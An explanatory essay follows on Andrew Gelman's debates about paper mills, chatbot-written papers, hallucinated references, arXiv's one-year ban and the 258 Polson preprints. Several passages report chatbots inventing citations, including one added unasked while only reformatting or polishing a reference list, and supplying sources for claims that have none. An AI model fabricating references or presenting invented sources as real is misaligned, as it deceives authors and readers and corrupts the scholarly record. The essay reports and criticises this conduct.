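# Andrew Gelman on AI-generated papers, fabricated citations and AI in peer review

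## How chatbots changed Gelman's view of what is wrong with science

Andrew Gelman is a professor of statistics and political science at Columbia University. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists standard textbooks on Bayesian statistics and regression, and many papers on why published findings fail to hold up. He also writes for Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, a blog that has published criticism of unreliable research for two decades. Other researchers post there, including the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, and readers argue at length in the comments, so views on the blog are not always Gelman's.

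A researcher who finishes a paper usually sends it to a journal, whose editor asks other researchers (the referees) to assess it before deciding whether to publish. This is peer review. Many authors also post the paper on a public server such as arXiv or SSRN, either before submitting it to a journal or instead of doing so. A paper posted this way is called a preprint. Universities and funders count a researcher's publications, and how often other papers cite them, when they hire, promote and award grants. This leads some researchers to buy from paper mills, businesses that produce papers in bulk and sell authorship or placement in journals. Chatbots, also known as large language models or LLMs, are a newer way to get a paper without doing the research. They learn from a very large body of writing and write text in answer to a prompt. In minutes they can produce something that looks like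 a research paper, including references, some of them to works that do not exist.

### Well-intentioned bad work

For years Gelman said that the big problem in science was well-intentioned bad work, not fraud. He had psychology in mind. He estimates that more than half of the papers in *Psychological Science*, the field's top journal, were junk at the worst point, which he places in about 2010 to 2015. He bases this on his impression as a reader, not on a count. He believes that very few of these papers involved invented data, and that well-connected, well-credentialed people were mining noise.

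Noise mining can happen without anyone intending it. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who makes twenty independent comparisons in data with no real effects therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Researchers choose which participants to drop, which outcome to report and whether to look at men and women separately, and each choice can seem reasonable once the data are in. If the theory is loose enough to explain a pattern or its opposite, whatever turns up will look like confirmation. Critics call such habits questionable research practices, or "p-hacking". In *Why we say that honesty and transparency are not enough* (2024), Gelman says he prefers "forking paths" because it describes the problem without accusing anyone.

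The slogan in that title comes from *Honesty and Transparency Are Not Enough*, an article Gelman wrote for *Chance*, a magazine of the American Statistical Association. Openness does solve some problems. One of the article's examples is a spreadsheet error by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which went unnoticed for years partly because outsiders had to rebuild the analysis from scratch. But openness cannot fix a study whose measurements are too crude to detect the effect being studied. In *The competing narratives of scientific revolution* (2018), Gelman calls this the kangaroo problem, comparing it to weighing a feather on a bathroom scale while the feather sits in the pouch of a jumping kangaroo. His example is a study of parents' beauty and the sex of their children.

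Suppose, using invented numbers, that attractive parents are 0.3 percentage points more likely to have a daughter, and a researcher compares two groups of 1,500 births. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the chance error, is about 1.8 points. To reach significance, the researcher has to find a gap of about 3.6 points, twelve times the true one, and roughly a third of the significant results will point in the wrong direction. Posting the data and being honest would not change these odds. This is why Gelman concluded in *more on replication crisis* (2016) that only better measurement could solve psychology's troubles, and that better statistics and preregistered replications (repeat studies with the analysis fixed in advance) would have little direct effect.

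Another reason he played down fraud was that if critics talk mostly about cheats, honest researchers conclude that their own work must be sound. In 2018, when journals were retracting papers by the Cornell food researcher Brian Wansink, Gelman objected in *people are missing the point on wansink* to press coverage that treated bad research as intentional. In *Statistics and science reform* (2022), a conversation with the economist Noah Smith, he still warned that "gaudy examples" of cheating draw attention away from noisy data and weak theory.

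### The paper-mill study

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, published in the journal PNAS in August 2025, unsettled Gelman. Reese Richardson, Spencer Hong, Jennifer Byrne, Thomas Stoeger and Luís Amaral looked for traces that organised fraud leaves in public records. Their data included 47,387 retractions, which are journals' formal withdrawals of papers, and comments on 105,325 articles at PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. They also combined experts' lists into a set of 32,786 papers suspected of coming from paper mills.

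Their most striking result concerns editors at PLOS ONE, which names the editor who accepted each paper. For each of 18,329 editors, Richardson and colleagues compared how many accepted papers the journal later retracted with the number expected by chance, given retraction rates in the years that editor was active. They ran the same test on papers with PubPeer comments, and looked for authors whose submissions went unusually often to the flagged editors. This left 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers and 30.2% of its retracted ones. By those figures, the journal has retracted roughly 6% of the papers the 45 accepted and less than 0.2% of the rest. Twenty-five of them had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. One cluster, active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of its own submissions to fellow members.

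Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, a blog post about the study, describes editors who "collude with authors". The study itself is more guarded, and cannot distinguish the work of commercial mills from that of informal circles of colleagues. One commenter on Gelman's blog asked whether to believe the claim about editors. The claim is hard to doubt for the 2020–2023 cluster, because the journal has retracted more than half of the papers that group accepted, in nearly identical notices that cite concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. A flagged editor outside the cluster may just have been careless.

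Gelman found the batch retractions particularly interesting. In 2023 most retractions came in batches of more than ten. A journal that withdraws a dozen papers on one day has presumably found a single problem behind them all, so publishers must know that they are dealing with organised production. Yet, according to Richardson, when people report groups of related papers, editors often reply that they will consider each paper separately on its merits.

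The number of suspected mill papers published each year has been doubling every 1.5 years, while scientific output as a whole doubles every 15. If both rates held for six years, suspected mill papers would increase 16-fold and total output about 1.3-fold, so the share of suspect papers in the literature would grow about twelvefold. Retractions, which double every 3.3 years, would grow only about 3.5-fold in that time. Richardson and colleagues estimate that journals will eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected mill papers.

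The 1.5-year figure deserves some suspicion because it is based on papers that somebody has caught, and more people are looking than before. The study acknowledges that fraud on this scale may always have existed and only now be coming to light. It also provides very little evidence about chatbots. Its network of 2,213 articles that share duplicated images clearly shows mass production, but the mills built their business before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Only 2.3% of those articles date from 2022 or later.

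### The post of 20 April 2026

Gelman discussed the study on his blog on 20 April 2026. He often schedules posts months ahead, so he may have changed his mind well before then. He now treats his account of psychology in the early 2010s as a description of a period that has ended ("But that was then, this is now"), though he does not retract it.

Even a worthless psychology experiment took some work, Gelman argues, since somebody had to recruit participants, collect responses and write up the result. With paper mills and chatbots, he writes, the extra effort of writing and publishing one more paper is essentially zero, so the motive for fraud grows. The claim is stronger for writing than for publishing, because a chatbot does not get a paper past an editor, and the brokers in the PNAS study charge for that service. Still, a cheaper manuscript lowers the total price of a published paper.

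Richardson's post, which Gelman quotes at length, uses a public goods game to explain why this spreads. Five players hold $10 each and may pay it into a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally among all five. If everyone pays, each gets back $15, a profit of $5. If one player holds back, the pot of $40 grows to $60 and everyone receives $12, so the four contributors gain $2 each and the defector gains $12. In laboratory versions, contributions usually fall as players notice this. Journals can punish defectors by retracting papers, and indexes can drop journals, but Richardson thinks both happen far too rarely to change the incentive to defect.

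Gelman goes further than the study in what he counts as fraud. He argues that typing some prompts into a chatbot and publishing the output as a paper is fraud, just as publishing textbook excerpts or copied Wikipedia text as new research is, because the author presents text as research when nobody did any. This kind of fraud doesn't require fake data or a villain. His typical culprit wants a contract extended or a place in a doctoral program, or has an adviser who is demanding publications. He distinguishes this from bad research, in which someone at least measured something, even if the measurement was useless.

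This keeps more of Gelman's old position than the word "fraud" suggests, because he still doesn't assume wicked motives. He now judges a paper by what its author did, regardless of the author's intentions or the quality of the prose. By that standard, a paper generated from three prompts is fraud, and a real experiment that its author wrote up with a chatbot's help presumably is not. But Gelman gives no rule in the post for someone who hands a chatbot a public dataset, asks for an analysis and checks the output lightly.

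### Whether junk in weak journals matters

Gelman allows that the answer may depend on the journal. Top journals may stay mostly free of fake papers, and for those he would still worry about bad research. But he thinks fake papers do damage wherever they appear, because they affect citation counts.

A commenter on the post disputed the alarm, arguing that Richardson and colleagues had looked for garbage in the disreputable fringes of publishing and found it. *Scientific Reports*, which the commenter considers a decent journal, is among the 50 journals with the most suspected paper-mill papers, but it has only 132 of them out of about 115,000 papers, or around 1 in 800. The rate is nearer 2% in the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules*, where the commenter would never publish. Over half of the 50 journals have since closed, been dropped from an index or been put on a warning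 list. The commenter also predicted that funders would not keep paying for rubbish.

This is partly right. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) also finds problem papers concentrated in a limited number of journals and publishers. Retraction rates differ by field too. In the PNAS study, about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 were retracted, while the rate peaked at about 4% for papers on microRNAs and cancer. But the 132 papers are only those that somebody has noticed, so 1 in 800 is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The confidence in funders also looks misplaced. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications from a network that sold authorship and found that grants had supported almost a quarter of them. Twelve of the papers had reached clinical guidelines and 57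 had reached policy documents.

A study of cancer research tests more directly whether strong journals avoid publishing paper-mill work. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted mill papers and ran it over 2.6 million cancer papers. It flagged 9.87% of them, and the share rose steeply over time even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles). A flag means only that the wording resembles that of known mill papers. The model's accuracy was 0.91, and at this scale a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 130,000 wrong flags, half the total. The estimate of prevalence is therefore uncertain, but the finding that the problem extends beyond weak journals is firmer.

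Adrian Barnett, a statistician on that team, then used the same tool to study citations. *Paper-mill fakes are cited twice as often as real papers* (Xu Yue, 2026), a Chinese-language report in *China Science Daily*, describes the results for 33,159 papers in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. The tool flagged 12.3% of the papers, which appeared in 19 of the 20 journals. Flagged papers were cited up to twice as often as the rest, and they tended to cite one another. They may have raised one journal's two-year citation rate by 10 to 21% a year. Barnett's explanation is that buyers get citations along with the paper.

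This is close to what Gelman predicted, and it weakens the commenter's case further, because the inflation appears in journals that researchers respect. Random false positives would shrink the citation gap, so they cannot explain it. The gap could arise if the tool flagged papers for sharing a fashionable topic rather than a mill template, because papers on a fashionable topic attract citations and cite each other. But the suspect papers had unusually high citations and low readership, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), which counts against that explanation. So Gelman's reply to the objection probably holds in molecular oncology. Nobody has shown the same for cosmology, which another commenter cited as a healthy science, or for Gelman's own fields.

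If citation counts are becoming unreliable, committees could ignore them. Gelman considers economics, where he has heard that almost all that matters is how many papers a person has in the "top five" journals. He dislikes the conformity this can enforce in style, subject, method and conclusions, and as an interdisciplinary researcher he likes to publish in many different places. A commenter added that economics has at least another 25 journals with high standards. There is a stronger objection that Gelman doesn't make, though his own account supports it. *Psychological Science* was the top journal in its field when, by his estimate, most of what it printed was junk. A committee that trusted only top journals would therefore screen out papers from paper mills but still accept findings mined from noise.

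Gelman ends without a proposal, writing, "I don't know what to think." He thinks the system is falling apart, and he finds it weird that he is still crafting his own articles one at a time and taking each through review, as he always has.

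## Citations that are invented, misdescribed or never read

A reader can usually find out in a minute with a search engine whether a cited paper exists, so the reference list is the easiest place to catch an author who published a chatbot's output without checking it. A hallucinated reference is a citation that a chatbot produced and that no reader can trace to a real work. Gelman connects such references with the much older habit of citing work one hasn't read, and people on his blog disagree about which does more harm.

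### How a false reference gets in

Some authors ask a chatbot to write a passage and supply the sources. The chatbot generates text that is probable given what it has learned, and because references follow a regular format (surnames, year, title, journal, page numbers), it can produce a convincing one without looking anything up. A commenter under Gelman's post *Don't cite sources you haven't read* (2026) wrote that chatbots don't separate fiction from nonfiction, so someone who asks what happened is likely to get an account of what probably happened. In the commenter's experience, a chatbot readily supplies citations for things "everyone knows", and it is very hard to get one to answer that no source exists.

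Some authors end up with invented citations after asking a chatbot only to format or polish their work. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Hullman (2026) describes a friend who, rushing to meet a deadline, gave a chatbot the full, correct citations for a paper and asked it to fix the formatting. After submitting the paper, the friend found an extra entry for a nonexistent paper that listed the friend as an author alongside some renowned researchers. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia's School of Nursing, describes a similar case in a Chinese-language interview, *Is AI creating a crisis in biomedical research?* (Lin Zichen, 2026). He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. Because he knew about hallucinations, he checked every citation, and he revised the text several times. The journal's editor still queried one reference, which proved to be a fake added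 by the chatbot.

An author can also get a citation wrong without any software, by copying it without opening the work. In *Zombie citations* (November 2026), Gelman checked all six citations that Google Scholar listed for *How many zombies do you know?* (2010), his spoof proposal for studying zombies through surveys. Five basically got the paper right. The sixth cited it for Gelman's claim that a single vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election. Gelman guesses that somebody copied the wrong line from his list of publications, and he blames carelessness because the mistake predates chatbots.

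Gelman estimates the error rate at one in six, but with six cases a 95% interval runs from below 1% to about 64%, so the estimate is close to useless. His procedure is more interesting because starting from a work he knows well and looking at who cites it lets him find misdescribed sources, which nobody would catch by checking that each reference exists.

### The rule, and three problems it doesn't solve

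Gelman's post of 22 May 2026 began with an email from Peter Dorman about a *Rolling Stone* article on citations to journals that don't exist. In the article, the philosopher Craig Callender says that nonexistent journals are the logical end product of existing trends, because many practices already make illegitimate articles look legitimate. Dorman adds that the trouble starts when authors cite sources they have never looked at, relying on what other people said about them or simply on the fact that others cited them. He thinks this "blind" citation makes everything else possible, and admits he has felt the temptation himself.

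Gelman agreed "100%". His rule is to cite only what you or a coauthor has read, or at least looked through. The rule is lenient, since it lets coauthors divide the reading and skim. It would still rule out every fake that comes from asking a chatbot for sources, because nobody can look through a paper that doesn't exist. It does less to prevent errors introduced by reformatting, since Hullman's friend may well have read everything on the original list. For that case, a better principle is one Gelman learned from his adviser, who never put his name on a document he hadn't read.

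A commenter pointed to an old convention for citing a source that an author can't get hold of. In a 1960 paper on flower colour, N. W. Simmonds listed an article on polyploid plants, marked it "Not seen", and named the book that had cited it. Readers could then see that he was relying on the book's account of the article, which might be wrong.

An author can follow Gelman's rule and still mislead people. His post quotes an earlier paper, written with a coauthor, on how unreplicable claims built on weak theory draw support from other publications. Sometimes the cited work is only loosely connected to the new study, because ideas such as mindfulness, nudging or mind-body unity are so general that almost any number of past studies might seem relevant. Authors can also cite studies that favour an idea and leave out failed replications and rival theories. Even a systematic meta-analysis, which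 pools the studies on a question, can go wrong if the whole subfield has the forking-paths problem. And authors misread individual studies, citing them for a general claim without looking at exactly what the researchers did or whether later work held up.

Suppose a paper on mindfulness and healing cites ten real studies, all of which its authors have read, and omits ten that found no effect. No check of the reference list would find a problem. Gelman advises readers not to trust what anyone writes about a cited study and to look at the study themselves. This is sound advice, but following it takes a lot of time. Biomedical papers average about 50 references, so few readers will look up more than the two or three that the argument depends on.

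### The NeurIPS papers

An independent analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, even though the conference had told its referees to flag hallucinations. The NeurIPS board said it would take significantly more effort to determine the implications. Even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of chatbots, it said, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a chatbot a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted citation.

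Hullman replied on 26 January 2026 in the post whose sarcastic title begins "Machine learning research is not serious research". She counts a reference as hallucinated if an average reader cannot work out, in a reasonable time, which paper it refers to. By that definition, a wrong page number does not count, but the board's example would if the chatbot had garbled the entry beyond recognition.

Hullman argues that people should treat invented references as seriously as invented experimental results, because authors cite earlier work partly as evidence for their claims. She holds this view regardless of how many there are, whether they got in by accident, or how likely the paper's main conclusions are to be right. She says authors who let a chatbot handle citations and leave no time to check them either don't understand what errors chatbots make or don't prioritize accuracy, and she mostly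 rules out the first explanation for machine-learning researchers. She isn't seeking to punish the 53 and thinks it matters little whether NeurIPS lets them make corrections. She objects that the board missed a chance to say it would not tolerate invented references in future, which tempts authors to keep taking the risk.

Topaz understood the danger, tried to check every citation and missed one. Hullman criticises people who set aside no time for checking, so the criticism doesn't strictly apply to him. But a programme committee sees only the finished paper and can't tell which authors tried to check.

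Gelman took Hullman's side in the comments, though he doesn't think machine learning or psychology is unserious as a field. The board's statement reminded him of how authors always say that a major error somebody found in their data analysis doesn't affect the conclusions. That makes him wonder why they did the analysis at all. If the references don't matter, why include them? He tells students to put only things that matter in a paper. He wrote that researchers who shrug off errors may be completely serious about their conclusions, but "they're not serious about the research itself."

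Other commenters answered his question by saying that authors include unnecessary references because referees and editors expect them. One complained that papers on health must cite some burden-of-disease study to explain why diseases are bad, and could sympathise with people who give this chore to a chatbot. Another said that in most of these papers the citations are irrelevant to the scientific content, because the authors are not using them to invoke an earlier theorem or result. On this view, a botched reference shows that an author was impatient with a formality, and is very weak evidence of whether a proof is correct.

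How far that excuses the authors depends on what the reference was for. A proof that relies on a lemma from a nonexistent paper has a gap, but a fake reference in an opening paragraph about why the topic is important doesn't affect the proof. The board's statement was true but not very informative, because the board said it had not yet worked out the implications for the 53 papers. The commenter who objected to the burden-of-disease ritual suggested that researchers reconsider which statements need a citation, and judge each hallucination accordingly. Although someone would have to read the papers, this seems more sensible than excusing every hallucination or treating every one as faked data.

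### Accidents, and who has to check

Gelman was more forgiving than some of his readers about how such errors happen. A commenter named Raghu wrote that a hallucinated reference amounts to admitting that none of the authors even glanced at the works they cited, and wanted conferences to reject the paper along with everything else from the researcher in charge. Gelman answered that the error might have come in during editing. One of his most influential papers had a major mistake in its second sentence. As he remembers it, a copy editor changed the text directly instead of suggesting changes, and he and his coauthor didn't read the edited version carefully enough to notice, since people rereading their own writing tend to see what they meant to write.

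Gelman thought the NeurIPS case was worse, because a program rather than a person had introduced the errors, but he drew the same lesson, that anyone who wants software to improve a text should ask for a list of suggested changes and enter them by hand, one at a time. Hullman's friend and Topaz would probably have caught their fakes that way. Nobody in the discussion had figures, but the reply to Gelman was that such accidents must be extremely rare, and that the vast majority of these authors had simply told a chatbot to write some text and provide references.

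Another commenter said that users could now avoid hallucinated references by telling the chatbot to open the actual paper and give an exact quotation, then having a second program check it. Only the laziest or least skilled users should still have the problem, the commenter said. Gelman misread this as an insult to readers who don't run every paper through a filter, and he was furious. He compared filtering every paper to having to check every $10 bill for forgery or make sure that the bus driver isn't a kidnapper. The commenter had meant lazy authors, and Gelman apologised. His underlying complaint still seems right to me, because an author can check a reference once, and if the author doesn't, every careful reader has to.

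The same commenter made a more interesting argument, that an invented reference can be less harmful than an incorrect reference to a real article. Incorrect references are common anyway, and readers can at least find out quickly that an invented one doesn't exist. A commenter under Gelman's May post agreed and gave an example from cell biology, in which a paper states that a certain type of cell expresses some molecule and cites a real article. That article may only speculate about the finding, cite another article for it, or not mention it. The reader has to go through the whole article to establish that the finding isn't there.

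This is true for readers who check. Most don't, so they notice neither an invented source nor an irrelevant one. Irrelevant citations may also persist after invented ones become rare. The librarian Aaron Tay writes that the remaining errors are subtler, namely small mistakes in bibliographic details and real papers "cited for claims they do not support". The latter is the misreading problem from Gelman's earlier paper, except that a machine can now do the misreading. Commenters proposed that authors give page numbers, or quote the passage they rely on, with every citation. Either would expose an irrelevant source much faster than a bare number in brackets, and an author who had never opened the source would struggle to comply.

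### How common invented references are

After his own near miss, Topaz led an audit of about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. *The Lancet* published the results as a letter in May 2026. The papers contained about 125 million references, and the team had to verify more than 97 million of them. A language model did part of the initial screening, and independent human reviewers validated the results. Topaz says the hardest part was avoiding false alarms, because ordinary typing errors and shortened titles can look like fabrication.

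He gives the system's accuracy as 91%. Presumably this covers only the references that the system flagged and people then checked. If it covered all references, the system would have made almost nine million mistakes, which would have hidden the fabricated references.

The audit found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026, which the team reports as a more than twelvefold rise. The later rate equals one fabricated reference for every 176 papers, or roughly one in every 8,800 references. Review articles, which other researchers rely on to summarise a field, had a higher rate than other papers. Publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. That is a poor record, although journals are slow to act and many of the papers must be recent, given such a steep rise.

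Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reports a much larger problem. The audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Its "conservative" estimate is 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. If those citations are all in the audited papers, the 2025 rate was at least 588 per 10,000 papers, since not all 2.5 million papers date from that year. Topaz's rate for early 2026 is a tenth of that. The preprint servers may explain part of the gap, because Yin finds more hallucinations in fields that took up AI quickly. The two teams may also differ on when a badly garbled reference counts as fake. I trust the direction of both studies more than either total.

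Yin's data also support blaming chatbots for the increase. Invented references are more frequent in manuscripts whose wording suggests AI assistance, and among small and early-career teams. These references disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent. The nonexistent paper that listed Hullman's friend alongside famous strangers fits this pattern. Fake citations can therefore distort who gets credit in a field even when no reader believes the claims they are cited to support.

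### arXiv's one-year ban

Preprint servers moderate submissions but don't peer-review them. The Next Web, in *ArXiv will ban researchers for a year if they submit papers they did not bother to read*, points out that machine-learning researchers cite and build on arXiv papers long before they are formally published, if they ever are. A false reference can therefore spread from arXiv as easily as from a journal, and often faster.

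On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that arXiv will ban authors from posting for a year if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a chatbot generated. After that, arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. FlowingData (2026) quotes his examples, which include hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes or a note that the numbers in a table are placeholders for real data. According to Gruber (2026), Dietterich told the news site 404 Media that a single offence is enough but that authors can appeal. The economics blog Economist Writing Every Day notes that the penalty applies to every listed author.

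Gelman's citation rule appeared eight days later, but he had written it months before and was not responding to the ban.

Hullman says that it doesn't matter whether the rest of the paper is sound, but Dietterich treats an invented reference as evidence that it may not be, because if the authors didn't check the chatbot's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Someone could test his claim by comparing error rates in papers with and without invented references. Topaz's experience counts against the strictest version of the claim, since a hallucinated reference proves only that one line wasn't checked. A leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers is far stronger evidence that a paper can't be trusted.

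The physics blog 4gravitons (2026) called the ban obviously a good idea. The main objection is to punishing all coauthors equally. luispedro, in *A few thoughts on #arXivgate*, argues that responsibility should fall on those with the power to change things, and worries about a junior author who can never again post an ordinary preprint. Dietterich's wording suggests a permanent restriction, because it sets no end to the peer-review requirement, but 4gravitons describes a kind of probation covering the next few papers. luispedro also says that requiring peer review before posting contradicts the concept of a preprint, though he thinks the critics argued their case badly and seemed lenient toward AI slop.

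Scott Gehlbach takes the opposite view. He thinks that putting your name on a paper means you have verified every claim, number and proof, run the code that a student wrote, and read the papers that someone else cited in the introduction. In his view, researchers who already do this have nothing to fear from arXiv. His standard is stricter than Gelman's citation rule, which lets an author rely on a coauthor's reading. Two coauthors who divide the reading as Gelman allows could both be barred from arXiv for a year if one of them has a chatbot reformat the reference list just before submission and it introduces false citations.

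Joint liability is easier to defend for references than for most errors, because even a coauthor who lacks the mathematics to check a proof can search for the titles in the final version. The open-ended second stage looks excessive. If Yin is right about where fakes cluster, it would fall heavily on small and early-career teams, who are least able to wait for a journal before showing their work.

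Enforcement may be the bigger difficulty. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). One expert quoted by Inside Higher Ed (2026) said arXiv was in a tricky situation because its stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely rather than to check their quality.

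*arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* (Avasthi, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. If 1.1% of them contained a hallucinated reference, as at NeurIPS, moderators would have to confirm hallucinated references in about 440 papers a month, and any of the authors could appeal.

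By October arXiv had adopted a blunter measure, which Gault (2026) also links to moderators' trouble in keeping up. It now limits each submitter to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total. Avasthi objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, when researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days. The cap also applies whether or not anyone checked the references.

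## Papers written with chatbots and the case of the 258 preprints

arXiv's cap of two submissions a month, which Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, credits with sharpening the debate about AI and low-quality research, would stretch 258 papers over almost eleven years. Nicholas Polson and his coauthors posted that many to SSRN in less than six months of 2026.

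Polson is a professor of econometrics and statistics at the University of Chicago's business school, where he has taught since 1991. Gelman, who knows him slightly, says Polson has done lots of solid work. Polson has tenure, unlike the insecure researchers Gelman had in mind in April.

### How the papers came to light

Li Sihui and An Jiaxin (2026) trace the story to 18 August in their Chinese-language report *104 papers in a month*. That day Auyon Siddiq, who teaches at UCLA's business school, wrote on social media that a tenured Chicago professor had posted 200 papers since January and sent at least one to a journal. On 26 August the economist Jeremy Horpedahl published his own count in *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026), on the blog Economist Writing Every Day. He found 258 papers for the year, 104 of them from August and six from that day. By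 comparison, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate whom Horpedahl calls extremely productive, had 15 publications and working papers in 2026.

Gelman later sorted the list by date and found that the year's first paper went up on 9 March. The rate was about one paper a day from then until the end of July, and four a day in August.

Horpedahl took it as obvious that AI had helped, but he wasn't especially hostile. He thought much of the extra work academics now produce is good. He wrote that any one of Polson's papers feels like something an academic might work on for a few months. Gelman opened one to see whether he agreed, and posted what he found on 27 August.

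He also guessed that the papers might be an experiment or a joke, or that somebody might be impersonating Polson. Impersonation looked more likely once readers noticed two SSRN profiles. Fung (2026), in *What can one believe?*, reported that the profile linked from Polson's university page had 16 papers, the newest from 2018, while the other had 262, with about seven thousand downloads and no citations. Fung called the missing citations a red flag, although most of the papers were too new to have been cited. Gelman's favourite explanation was that the papers were meant to educate. He suggested that Polson had insights to share and had perhaps programmed a bot to turn prompts into papers and post them.

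Gelman also quoted a conjecture by the economist Michael Makowsky, who had written on 22 August about "intellectual squatting". A researcher can have an idea in minutes but needs years to persuade others that it is sound and original. Someone who has several ideas a day can develop only a few of them, and may hate seeing others get credit for the rest. With an hour of prompting, that person can use a chatbot to turn each idea into a complete-looking paper, then ask for a citation if somebody later does the real work. In Li and An's account, Makowsky compares this to setting down a block of marble with a sketch stuck to it and then claiming part of the credit from whoever carves the statue. Gelman couldn't see what Polson would gain, and remarked that anyone who wants to get an idea out quickly can write a blog post.

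### "Theories of Human Connection"

The paper Gelman opened is an 80-page attempt to combine evolutionary biology, psychology, economics, game theory and Hindu philosophy into one account of intimate relationships. It builds to a chapter called "The Cumulative Model: A Unified Theory of Human Connection" and, on page 75, a "Master Equation". Gelman did not think it read like a normal academic paper.

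He complained specifically about a chapter on John Gottman, a psychologist famous for predicting which couples will divorce. Polson and Sokolov repeat, even in the abstract, that Gottman's models are right more than 90% of the time. Such a figure means little if researchers calculate it on the same couples whose outcomes they used to build the formula. In an extreme case, someone who records nineteen random numbers for each of twenty couples can always find a weighted sum that perfectly separates those who divorced from those who didn't, but the sum would be useless for predicting the outcome of a twenty-first couple. Gelman supposed that the prompts had not included an instruction to be sceptical of implausible claims.

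An anonymous commenter later compared the paper with the books it cites and reported much worse:

- Four chapters open with quotations that the commenter could not find in the cited books, which are by Desmond Morris, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Diane Vaughan, and Paramahansa Yogananda.
- Polson and Sokolov credit Yogananda with the "key insight" that a romantic relationship is a laboratory for overcoming selfishness. The commenter says that the word "laboratory" appears in the cited autobiography only where Yogananda discusses science and medicine.
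- They write that Gottman and the mathematician James Murray "found" that a partner's small moods have little effect while strong ones suddenly have a large effect. According to the commenter, Gottman and Murray merely chose that pattern as one possible form for their model.
- In one equation, contradictory messages between partners increase their connection, although the text treats such messages as harmful.

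Readers can't easily check this list, because SSRN has removed the paper. A chatbot may also have helped write the list, since Pangram, a program that tries to detect machine-written text, rated the comment 57% AI-generated. (It rated Sokolov's reply to Gelman 58%.) But some of the commenter's points can be confirmed. The commenter complained that the authors miscount their own material, and the passages Gelman quoted show that they do. The abstract refers to fourteen thinkers, but the preface names sixteen and still omits the psychologist John Bowlby, whose work the abstract describes. The commenter also noted that a 93% figure Sokolov cited in the paper's defence comes from a study that followed couples for fourteen years, as the study's title confirms, while the paper says six years.

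The missing quotations are the most serious charge, since inventing a quotation is as bad as inventing a reference. For now the charge rests on the commenter's word. Sokolov could easily refute it by giving the page numbers.

### Why Gelman thinks the collection does harm

Gelman guesses that the 258 papers have negative net value, because the time people waste on them outweighs any good they contain. If the papers average 30 pages and a reader spends two minutes on each page, one paper takes an hour and all of them take 258 hours, or more than six working weeks. Thirty pages is a modest estimate, since the three lengths Horpedahl mentions are 27, 32 and 58. If each of the seven thousand downloads led to just fifteen minutes of reading, readers have already spent 1,750 hours, close to a working year.

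The main burden on readers is sorting the 258 preprints, since nobody has to read them all. If one in twenty were worth reading and a reader needed ten minutes to judge each, finding a good one would take more than three hours on average. Ten minutes may not be enough if Horpedahl is right that each looks like ordinary academic work.

Gelman also argues that a chatbot adds length without adding ideas. He writes that when it turns a few hundred words of prompts into ten thousand words of text, it "just adds pages and pages of froth", so readers would do better with the prompts. This is persuasive for "Theories of Human Connection", where anything not in the prompts presumably came from books that readers could consult directly. It is less persuasive for the papers that contain theorems or regressions. A one-line request for a proof can produce thirty pages, which may contain something the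 person asking did not know. Whether those pages are froth depends on whether the proof is correct and interesting, not on the length of the prompt.

### Sokolov's reply

Vadim Sokolov, a systems engineer at George Mason University and a coauthor of "Theories of Human Connection", replied in the comments. He accepted the criticism of the Gottman chapter, said the authors had not known about the methodological problem, and promised a correction, but he rejected nearly all the other criticism.

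Sokolov argued that Gelman had found one inadequately qualified claim in one preprint and had gone on to suggest that the authors might not have read their papers, that a bot might have posted them and that the whole collection was worse than useless. Gelman had ended up writing of "all the fake papers", and Sokolov objected that a preprint with errors is not a fake paper. He said that the account was genuine and that the named researchers had produced and posted the work. He said many of the papers grew out of notes, mathematics, code, lecture material and partial drafts accumulated over years, while others were newer and relied much more on AI. The authors had used AI repeatedly while developing and writing the papers, rather than just typing a prompt and uploading the result. One paper, about a chess scandal, went through several rounds of refereeing before *CHANCE* published it.

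He added that Gelman had known Polson professionally for years and could have asked him. Calling a colleague's work fake on one of the most widely read blogs in statistics has consequences. One commenter had already said he would spend no time on anything Polson submitted to his journal.

Gelman had said earlier in the thread that he hadn't been in touch with Polson for several years and that asking had seemed awkward, though he admitted he could have sent a quick email. Sokolov is right about this, since an email might have settled the impersonation question before Gelman raised it in public.

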